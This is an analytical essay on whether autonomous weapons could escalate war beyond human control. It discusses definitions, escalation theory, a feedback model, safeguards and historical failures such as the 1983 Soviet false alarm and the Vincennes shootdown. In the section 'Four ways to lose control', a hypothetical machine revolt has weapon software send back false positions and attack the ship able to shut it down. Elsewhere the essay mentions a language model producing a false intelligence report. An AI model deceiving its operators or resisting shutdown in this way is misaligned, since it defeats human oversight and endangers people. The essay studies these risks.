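# Could autonomous weapons escalate a war beyond human control? The evidence, and the limits of science fiction as a guide

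## Autonomous weapons and what losing control would mean

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict such weapons. In November 2026, more than 120 countries negotiated in Geneva and agreed only to spend two more years on proposals that may not be binding, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

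Much of that argument concerns law and ethics, such as who is responsible for a killing that no person ordered. A separate worry is that these weapons could start or widen a war while the people nominally in charge only watch. People who hold this view often warn that a conflict could "spiral out of control", and sceptics often reply that the fear comes from films. But "out of control" can refer to several quite different events, and evidence about one may tell us almost nothing about another.

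### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where "engage" means attack. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

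The definition depends mainly on the word "select". A homing missile that steers itself towards an aircraft counts as "semi-autonomous" if a person chose that aircraft. The person may also choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a whole class of targets, such as any tank of a certain model, is too broad. The Just Security article describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the commander has still selected the targets if the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one.

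Hardware doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous either. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator makes the final decision on each attack, so in practice it is semi-autonomous. A change of policy and settings could make it autonomous, and a commander might want to make that change in a crisis.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 revision of the directive kept the 2012 definition. But on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, but a newer text may since have replaced the 2023 one.

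Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has used a definition with the same core: a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It also explains that, once activated, the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

The two definitions differ in scope and purpose. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines and cyber weapons, whereas a landmine fits the Red Cross wording fairly well, because it goes off when a sensor registers weight, regardless of whose it is. The Red Cross wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and Mother Jones reports that it called for binding rules within a year. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Human Rights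 Watch pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA. Both definitions, though, describe weapons that attack without a person having chosen the specific target, and this matters most for the question of escalation.

That feature separates autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew operates from elsewhere. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with a Reaper over the Black Sea, and an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, uses the collision to argue that "automated and autonomous" systems encourage commanders to take risks. That may be true, but a Russian pilot flew the fighter and American operators flew the drone, so the incident is evidence about removing people from the aircraft, not about letting software choose targets.

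A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which reportedly incorporates Anthropic's Claude, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text). In the memo's sketch of how such a system might work, the software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and an officer authorises the strike.

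Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider that a mistake, because the software has shaped the choice before the officer sees it. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, goes further and would count the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That may be sensible as regulation, but it is still useful to distinguish the software from autonomous weapons when analysing escalation, because an attack proposed by a decision-support system needs a person who could refuse it. Researchers can measure how often people do refuse.

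### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop attacks. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if the operator falls asleep. A weapon with a human in the loop will not fire, because it needs the operator's approval. With a human on the loop, it can still fire, but the operator is not awake to stop it. If the human is out of the loop, the operator could not intervene even if awake.

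Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The latter are still autonomous, even when an official offers reassurance that a human is supervising them. Under the Pentagon's directive, the supervisor should be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which takes time. But the directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships and other platforms against very fast or numerous attacks, and target objects rather than people. The exemption is reasonable because a slow defence would fail against a missile salvo, but it covers the situations in which a supervisor has the least time to supervise.

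US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive did not contain that phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that "appropriate" was deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander can exercise some of that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target. The directive requires weapons to finish their attacks within such limits, and otherwise to stop or request further input from the operator. So a weapon with nobody in the loop can still be under a fair amount of human control, if the limits are tight and the weapon stays inside them.

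### Four ways to lose control

In a hypothetical case, a frigate is patrolling a strait that two states both claim, with four armed, uncrewed boats ahead of it. The captain has set the boats to attack anything within a ten-mile-wide area that matches the profile of a missile boat. A petty officer watches them on a screen and can call them off. The rival state has a coastguard cutter and some armed drones nearby. At two in the morning, one of the uncrewed boats sinks a fishing trawler.

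Suppose the boat's recognition software has a fault. A second trawler comes to pick up survivors, and the boat sinks that one too. The petty officer sends the stop order, but jamming blocks it. This is a *runaway weapon*, one that attacks the wrong target and keeps attacking. The Pentagon calls the initial mistake an "unintended engagement", and its definition of failure lists jamming, decoys and human error as well as software bugs. The boat will eventually run out of ammunition or fuel, which limits the harm. But that limit may be higher than it looks, because all four boats run the same software and the other three probably have the same fault.

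Now suppose instead that nothing is broken. The rival's drones have a standing setting to attack whatever opens fire near the cutter, and they hit the boat. The other three boats have a similar setting and shoot at the drones. Missile batteries on shore join in, also automatically, and both states have lost ships before either duty officer has worked out who shot first. This is a *flash war*, a conflict that grows through the interaction of opposing automated systems faster than humans can intervene. Every machine has performed as designed. The problem lies in the combination, which nobody could test beforehand because neither navy will show the other its settings. (Whether real systems would drive each other upward like this, or just stop, is a matter of dispute.)

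Alternatively, the machines stop after the trawler sinks, but the rival cabinet concludes that the sinking was an ambush and orders an air strike on the frigate for the next morning. This is *human escalation*, in which leaders escalate because of what a machine did or advised. It can happen without any autonomous weapon. A decision-support system on the frigate might flag the cutter as about to attack, and the captain, with ninety seconds to choose, might believe it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely. In human escalation, somebody could have said no at every step. A rule that a human must approve each attack would not have prevented the captain's mistake, because the captain was the human who approved it.

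The remaining possibility is a *machine revolt*, as in the *Terminator* films, where a defence computer turns on the people who built it. The boats' software pursues an aim of its own, and the recall order gets in the way. So the boats send back false positions and then attack the frigate, the only ship able to switch them off. On the petty officer's screen, this might at first look just like the jammed stop order. The difference would show up later, because a boat in revolt changes its behaviour to defeat each new attempt to stop it, whereas a boat with a simple fault goes on making the same error whatever the crew tries.

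Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the word "misalignment" for any case in which a system pursues objectives that diverge from what its operators intend. One of their examples is a system that learns in training to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. This defect could be lethal, but it does not involve the system turning against its makers. Evidence that military AI can be misaligned in this sense is therefore not yet evidence for a machine revolt.

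One of the four events can also lead to another. A runaway boat could set off a flash war, and the damage could then lead two cabinets to escalate the war themselves. However, the events need different remedies. A stop order that gets through the jamming would deal with the runaway boat, but not with a cabinet that has already decided it is under attack.

### Kinds of escalation, and the ladder

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Strategists call it vertical when the fighting gets more intense and horizontal when it spreads, for instance to new places.

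Analysts also sort escalation by intention. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes two kinds that nobody wants. *Accidental* escalation follows from an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction. *Inadvertent* escalation follows from an intentional act that the other side takes as more serious than it was meant to be. In *deliberate* escalation, one side intentionally raises the level of the conflict.

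These labels fit single steps better than whole wars, and the strait example includes all of them. The escalation was inadvertent when the captain put the boats into autonomous mode as a precaution and the rival navy took it as preparation for an attack. The sinking of the trawler was accidental, and the air strike was deliberate. The flash war is harder to label because nobody intended the exchange of fire, but nothing malfunctioned and both navies chose their settings on purpose. "Inadvertent" is probably the closest, since each side thought of its own settings as defensive.

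The rival cabinet, of course, cannot see any of these labels. It sees a sunken trawler and has to guess whether the cause was a fault or an order, and the essay on The Forge treats that difficulty as one of the main ways in which such systems could cause escalation. (The essay also uses "inadvertent" for escalation that starts with a machine's error. On Sacks's definitions that is accidental.)

Autonomy does not necessarily make misreading more likely. Sacks considers a naval blockade whose machines will fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the weapons behave predictably and the other side has understood the warning, both sides know how close a vessel can come before it is fired on. He rates this as the most stable of his scenarios. If the weapons are unpredictable and the other side has not understood the warning, both sides have to guess when the weapons will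 fire.

Analysts often use the *escalation ladder* of the American strategist Herman Kahn to describe how far a conflict has gone. His 1962 version has sixteen rungs, from "subcrisis disagreement" on the first to all-out war on the fifteenth and its aftermath on the sixteenth. Sending armed boats into the strait is a show of force, on rung 4. Sinking the trawler is an act of violence, on rung 6, and a brief exchange of fire is a limited military confrontation, on rung 7. If the air strike leads to a controlled local war, the two states have reached rung 12 and skipped most of the rungs in between.

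As that jump suggests, the ladder is more useful for locating a conflict than for explaining how it escalates. Richard Smoke, a later theorist whose work the essay on The Forge summarises, focused on limits that both sides recognise and have so far respected. He argued that an act escalates a conflict when it crosses such a limit, however small the act, so killing one sailor can matter more than destroying ten drones. He called escalation uncontrolled when someone crosses a limit without appreciating the full consequences, and the opponent's likely response crosses further limits. This is about the closest the older literature comes to describing a war "spiralling out of control", and it can happen without autonomous weapons.

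Different kinds of evidence bear on the four events. The evidence on runaway weapons comes from accident records, test results and combat reports. The evidence on flash wars is mostly indirect and comes from theory, simulations, and the behaviour of financial markets in which trading programs react to one another. Human escalation is the best documented. Historians have studied past crises and false alarms, and researchers have run experiments and wargames (structured simulations of a conflict in which players make decisions and face the consequences), with people and, more recently, language models playing the leaders. Machine revolt appears in more films than the other three. Apart from films, the material on it consists of laboratory tests of AI systems, theoretical arguments about what goals such systems might develop, and the estimates of experts, who disagree.

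## Theory: how fighting between machines could escalate, and why it might not

No two armed forces have yet fought a flash war, so the case for expecting one rests on reasoning about how two sets of machines would interact. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, did much to popularise the term. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), by a German physicist and political scientist respectively, sets out the argument in some detail.

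### Interaction at machine speed

The argument that fighting between machines could escalate begins with the military incentive to act quickly. A weapon that waits for a person's decision loses up to a few seconds while signals travel and perhaps a few minutes while the person thinks. That delay can be fatal against a weapon that doesn't wait, so each side hands more of the fighting to software. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines decide to kill only when events moved too fast for people to react. He added that the Pentagon might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

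Altmann and Sauer then imagine a political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones operate close to each other. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack by dodging or by shooting before the other side destroys the swarm. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction could start the shooting. As with the boats in the strait, neither side could have tested the encounter beforehand.

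Altmann and Sauer cite two cases as evidence that interacting programs can escalate out of control. One is the 2010 "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange. The other happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers each used pricing software that reacted to the other's price. Within weeks, an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in before anyone had bought the book.

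The textbook example supports only part of the argument. The book's price took weeks to climb, and a person could have stopped it at any time. The price rose because of the rule each program followed, and speed contributed very little.

### A feedback model with invented numbers

Some simple mathematics helps to separate the two. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the causes of war, described an arms race with a pair of equations:

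dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievances that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race settles down if ab is greater than kl, and grows without limit if kl is greater than ab.

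An exchange of fire is a simpler example of the same idea. The numbers here are invented. Side A fires one shot by mistake. B's software fires 1.1 shots on average in response to each incoming shot, and A's software fires 1.2 in response to each of those. A round trip, from one of A's volleys to the next, takes four seconds. A's second volley is therefore 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 shots, its third is 1.32² (about 1.74), and its volley after n round trips is 1.32ⁿ. A minute contains fifteen round trips, so one mistaken shot grows into a volley of about 64 (1.32¹⁵) in a minute, which leaves an officer little time to intervene.

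Now suppose that B's software ignores some incoming shots, perhaps those that are clearly going to miss, and fires back an average of only 0.75 shots for each one A fires. The combined factor falls to 0.9. After a minute A's volley is down to a fifth of a shot, so the shooting has probably stopped. Over the whole exchange A fires about ten shots, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. A's settings are as aggressive as before, but whether the exchange grows or dies out depends only on the product of the two factors, so restraint on one side can be enough to prevent escalation.

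Changing the speed changes only how long the exchange takes. With a round trip of four hours, the factor of 1.32 still produces a volley of 64, but it takes two and a half days, which gives the two governments time to talk. With a factor of 0.9 and a round trip of 0.4 seconds, the exchange still dies out after about ten shots, only sooner. A faster exchange therefore escalates only if the response rule amplifies, in which case speed determines whether anyone has time to step in.

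A factor above 1 isn't hard to get. A rule to answer every attack with two missiles, in case the first misses, would produce one, and so would a network that brings in more launchers each time one comes under fire. Other effects lower the factor. A sunken boat can't reply, and decoys or good defences may stop the software from registering an attack. We can't tell from theory which effects would be stronger, and the answer would differ from one pair of forces to another.

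Several harmless incidents in a row wouldn't show that a navy's settings were safe either. The factors of 1.1 and 1.2 are averages, since shots come in whole numbers. If the number of replies to each shot varies randomly around those averages (following a Poisson distribution), about three in four exchanges that begin with a single shot die out by chance, even though the combined factor is 1.32.

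### Ammunition, caps and distance

Without limits, A would be firing about a billion shots at a time after five minutes in this model. Real forces would run out of ammunition, so the table keeps the factor at 1.32 but adds some limits, again with invented numbers.

| Limit | Automatic fire ends after | Shots fired by both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 shots in stock on each side | about 60 seconds | 400 |
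| The same stock, and at most 10 shots in any volley | about 100 seconds | 400 |
| At most 20 automatic shots in total on each side | 28 seconds | 40 |
| At most 20 automatic shots for A, no limit for B | 30 seconds | 42 |

Ammunition does stop the exchange, but only once both sides have emptied their magazines. Doubling the stock would prolong the fighting by a mere ten seconds or so, because the volleys have become so large by then. A cap on each volley turns out to be a disappointing safeguard. It buys forty seconds, which might be enough for somebody to intervene, but if nobody does, all 400 shots still get fired. The cap on total automatic fire works much better, and it works almost as well when only one side adopts it. B's software shoots only in reply, so once A falls silent, B has nothing left to answer. (A real opponent might treat A's silence as an opening and attack, which is the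 main reason a commander would dislike such a cap.)

The model also counts shots without accounting for what they hit. On Kahn's escalation ladder, four hundred shots between uncrewed boats could rank below a single missile hitting a barracks. A flash exchange can become a flash war only if the fighting spreads to targets that governments care about, either because the weapons' settings allow it or because leaders decide to widen the fighting.

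A four-second round trip implies short distances. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 1.4 kilometres in two seconds, so the model describes forces within about a mile of each other. If the two sides instead fire cruise missiles across 300 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour, each flight takes 20 minutes. Using software to cut each decision from two minutes to one second then shortens the round trip from 44 minutes to just over 40. The pace of such a fight depends mostly on the weapons' travel time, so faster decisions barely change it. Altmann and Sauer make a related point about the false alarms of the Cold War, the best known of which was the Soviet one in 1983. People had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

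But travel time protects a side only if it chooses to wait before responding. Radar can detect a launch long before the missile lands. If B's software responds to launches rather than hits, each round of attack and response again takes only the few seconds that the computers need. Travel time also gives no protection against lasers, jamming and cyberattacks, which arrive almost at once.

### Cheaper fights, and losses that are easier to absorb

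All of this concerns what happens after fighting starts. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, a group of mostly Harvard-based AI researchers and neuroscientists, worry in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that fighting will also start more often. Governments hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die and the public will notice. If machines replace the soldiers, governments have less reason to hesitate. A strong state that invades a weak one then faces less anger at home, and two evenly matched states become more willing to risk small clashes, any of which could widen.

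This mechanism doesn't depend on malfunctions or superhuman AI. Better engineering makes it worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than human troops do. They also expect weaker states that can't inflict casualties on the battlefield to adapt, perhaps by using terrorism or assassination to hurt the aggressor.

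Altmann and Sauer extend the argument to surprise attacks. Swarms put no crews at risk, cost little, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. They concede that a low price does not by itself make a state more likely to use a weapon, but think that these three features together give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

The absence of crews can also limit escalation. When the Reaper went down after the collision over the Black Sea in 2023, the United States protested but did not respond with force. Restraint would probably have been harder if airmen had died. In the model's terms, losing machines instead of people may lower the response factor.

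So the same feature may make clashes more frequent but each clash less dangerous, and the number of wider fights depends on both effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that uncrewed weapons triple the number of clashes but make each one only a quarter as likely to grow into a wider fight. Wider fights then become 25 per cent rarer. If the weapons only halve the chance that a clash grows, wider fights become 50 per cent more common. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give good reasons to expect more clashes, but they don't show how much the chance of each clash growing would change, so their conclusion about wider wars doesn't follow.

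A government can tolerate the loss of its own machine fairly easily, but it can't so easily tolerate harm that someone else's machine does to its people. Arguments that fighting between machines might not escalate tend to leave this out. The crew of the sunken trawler in the strait would be dead whether a machine or a human gunner had fired.

### Signals that machines miss

In a crisis, people use force to communicate as well as to destroy. A captain fires across another ship's bow, or lets a vessel come closer than orders allow, and the other captain usually understands. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) treats escalation as mainly a matter of perception. Johnson expects AI to add new steps in escalation that rivals have no shared understanding of, so each may misjudge how far the other thinks the conflict has escalated.

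In the strait, the rival's coastguard cutter could fire a warning shot well ahead of one of the uncrewed boats. The boat's software can identify gunfire but can't tell a warning shot from an attack, so the boat would shoot back. The cutter's crew would learn that showing restraint gets them shot at. RAND, an American research institute, raised a similar concern after a wargame in 2020.

It is also harder for governments to signal their intentions through machines. If a captain holds fire under provocation, the rival learns that a person chose to be careful, but if an autonomous boat holds fire, the rival learns only that nothing triggered the boat's rule for firing, or perhaps that its sensors missed something. A government that blames a software fault may also be telling the truth and have no way to prove it.

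Engineers could write a rule for warning shots. Supporters of autonomous weapons also hope that machines will be more patient than people, because a machine has no life to lose and can wait before it returns fire. A predictable machine can send a clearer signal than a frightened crew, as in Sacks's blockade, where both sides know exactly when the machines will shoot. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes writing on flash wars for dwelling on the risks and neglecting how better information could help states to bargain.

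These replies have some force, since human officers often misread each other. But a rule reassures a rival only if the rival knows it. Navies keep their rules for opening fire secret with good reason, because an opponent who knows exactly what will make a boat fire also knows how much it can do without being fired on. Sacks's blockade avoids this problem because its purpose is to announce a line, but a patrol in disputed water usually has no such line to announce.

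### The fear of losing too fast

Machines could also destabilise a crisis before they fire, because of how leaders prepare for them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sets out this argument and several replies to it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He defines strategic stability as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to start or widen a war, so that any war would have to be deliberate.

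AI could upset this by speeding up conventional fighting. A government might then fear losing a war, or its leaders, before it had time to think about using nuclear weapons. To prepare for that, it might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. Or it might choose pre-delegation, which means giving commanders authority to launch without a further order. Both leave less chance to discover that an alarm is false. The Soviet system called Perimeter is a Cold War precedent. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it passed launch authority to local commanders.

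Johnson describes a second route to the same danger. Some command centres and warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and China keeps the two kinds of missile mixed together. An American strike meant to blind China's conventional missiles could therefore look to Beijing like the start of an attempt to disarm its nuclear force. Chinese leaders would face what strategists call "use it or lose it" pressure if they believed the strike could disarm China, even if it couldn't. Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information at a critical moment.

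Horowitz, by contrast, argues that the pessimists assume leaders will act against their own obvious interests. Leaders want to control escalation, and an automatic trigger takes that control away. War plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, so faster defeat is less new than it sounds. Early-warning software could even help by recognising a launch sooner, which would give the president or general secretary more time to think.

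Leaders usually prefer to keep their options open, but that may not be enough to prevent escalation. As the American strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out during the Cold War, a threat can be more convincing when the person making it visibly can't back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, a leader might delegate the decision to a machine because doing so gives up control, hoping the threat will never have to be carried out.

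Horowitz's other main reply is that militaries want their systems to work and won't trust software that fails. This is fairly persuasive for nuclear warning. There is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones, and generals would have good reason to distrust the result. The argument is weaker for a cheap drone, where a mistake does less harm and the enemy may already have one. A military can also want a system to work and still misjudge whether it does. Horowitz describes users trusting a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. He thinks the danger is greatest in the early stage.

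### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Horowitz argues that whether the optimists or the pessimists will be right depends mainly on second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A government that is sure of its second strike can wait for confirmation, so it has little reason to accept unreliable AI to save a few minutes. But a government may accept a machine that is sometimes wrong if it fears losing its weapons in the first hour, because that looks worse. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

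He mainly compares Russia with the United States. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, which could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. The American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, and the US decided against an uncrewed nuclear version.

The comparison fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world and so isn't an obvious example of a state with a doubtful second strike. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in automation to its weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it isn't the main cause in the theory. He also suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own officers, which would explain Russia's interest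 too. With so few nuclear states, and so little public information about their software, it's hard to tell these explanations apart. Horowitz says the evidence can't yet settle the matter.

The theory is reassuring only as long as submarines and mobile missile launchers are easier to hide than to find, and AI could change that. Drones and software that track them would make a second strike less certain, and governments that now feel safe might no longer feel so. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher can move between the moment a drone spots it and the moment a missile arrives, and an attacker would have to find nearly all of the launchers at once. Small underwater vehicles have limited power and struggle to communicate, and watching even a narrow passage would take a great many sensors.

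### RAND's six routes to war

Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, four researchers at RAND, took a broader view in 2025 in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Four of their six hypotheses concern the reasons leaders might have for choosing war:

- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage, and attack first to prevent it.
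- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders look for a foreign enemy to distract the public.

In the fifth, AI takes military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control, and starts or worsens a crisis. In the sixth, decision-support systems give leaders false or overly hawkish advice. A possible example came to light in September 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to produce a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, and that US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

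The RAND researchers conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. When something goes wrong, institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures limit the damage.

This seems sound as a judgement about whether leaders will choose a major war, but it is less convincing about accidents at machine speed. Apart from some of the technical safeguards, every restraint on the list depends on people having time to pick up the phone, consult an ally or remember what nuclear war would mean. A flash exchange would be over before anyone could do these things. The restraints would come into play afterwards, when the two governments decide how to respond, and that may well be enough to prevent a major war, though not the loss of a few ships.

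### Caps, time limits and agreements about incidents

If a runaway exchange needs both speed and an amplifying rule, changing either would help. A cap on total automatic fire does this directly. A time limit works in much the same way. The boats in the strait could go back to needing human approval thirty seconds after their first shot unless an officer renewed their permission. Both safeguards still work under jamming because the boats stop by default, whereas the petty officer's stop order had to reach them. The limits of time and place in the Pentagon's directive work on the same principle.

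Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast. Altmann and Sauer point out that these work because an authority enforces them on traders, and that states have no such authority above them. They consider an agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between swarms and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any state able to build swarms would give up so much military capability. They prefer a treaty that bans autonomous weapons altogether, which seems at least as hard to get.

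Either treaty would be hard to verify. Autonomy may be only a software setting, so an inspector could examine a weapon and find no sign of it, and the owner could change the software minutes after the inspector left. Altmann and Sauer suggest putting a "glass box" in each weapon, a secure recorder that logs everything that passes between the weapon and its operators. A state that suspected another of a breach could ask for the encrypted records to be sent to an international body. This would catch a violation only after it happened, but it might deter some.

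Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose keeping a substantial human presence on the battlefield and having states disclose where they deploy autonomous weapons. Having soldiers at risk makes a government slower to start a fight, but it also makes an incident harder to ignore once the fight has begun. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't say whether keeping soldiers there would reduce the number of wider wars.

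States have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in a nuclear launch, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Horowitz would like more states to join, but expects the most reluctant to be those least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. According to his theory, those are also the states whose promises would matter most.

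His other proposal is more modest, an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement set up notification procedures and information exchanges to reduce misunderstandings during naval encounters, and Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under a new version, states would tell each other about autonomous systems they deploy and about accidents involving them. He expects it to work best in peacetime. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a government that blamed an attack on a software failure. The glass box might help, since the government could hand over the log to show that no officer had ordered the attack. But this would reveal how the weapon works, which some governments would probably prefer to keep secret.

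## Past failures of automated weapons, warning systems and markets

Armed forces and stock exchanges have relied on automated systems for decades, and there are detailed records of some of the failures. For each of these failures, we can ask what the machine did, what people did, how long they had to act, and whether the conflict widened afterwards.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right that the alarm was false; sunlight reflecting off clouds had set it off (Scharre, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, 2016).

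If the missiles had been real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Their hotline to Washington wouldn't have helped much, because the Americans would have denied a real attack too. The false alarm also came at a bad time, because NATO was about to hold an exercise, Able Archer 83, which some Soviet leaders feared was cover for a surprise attack.

We don't know that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He had no authority to launch anything. His report would have gone to senior officers, who might have doubted the alarm for the same reason he did, and Scharre accepts that we can only guess what they would have done. The case does show the value of a person who can check a machine's output against information the machine lacks, such as what a sensible American attack would look like. But Petrov did this by departing from his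 instructions, and another officer might have followed them.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Five years after Petrov distrusted a machine's false warning, the crew of an American cruiser acted on the opposite of what their radar had recorded.

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force also used the Bandar Abbas airport. The cruiser carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Captain William Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. Two missiles hit the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

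The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. According to the tapes, the plane climbed steadily and had reached about 13,500 feet when the missiles struck. The only identification signal the main system recorded from it was one that civilian aircraft use. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to do so.

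The crew made two mistakes. Shortly after take-off, one operator's console picked up an Iranian military signal, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set the console to listen at the airport's distance, and the setting stayed there as the airliner flew away. He announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, another crew member began wrongly reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship.

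The small display at that man's station would have shown the plane climbing. But the large screens in front of Captain Rogers couldn't show altitude in real time, so he relied on what people told him. The officer he trusted most to watch the air threat passed on the false reports without checking his own console. A navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack discard information that doesn't fit. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, including intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend and the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas.

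Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, puts more of the blame on the computers. Cox, who directed the navy's history office, writes that the system had merged two tracking numbers for the airliner, keeping 4131 and reassigning 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him it was descending. This would explain the answer he got, but it doesn't so easily explain why a man whose display showed the airliner climbing kept calling out a descent.

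The inquiry's senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the plane was still approaching and hadn't answered any warnings. Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

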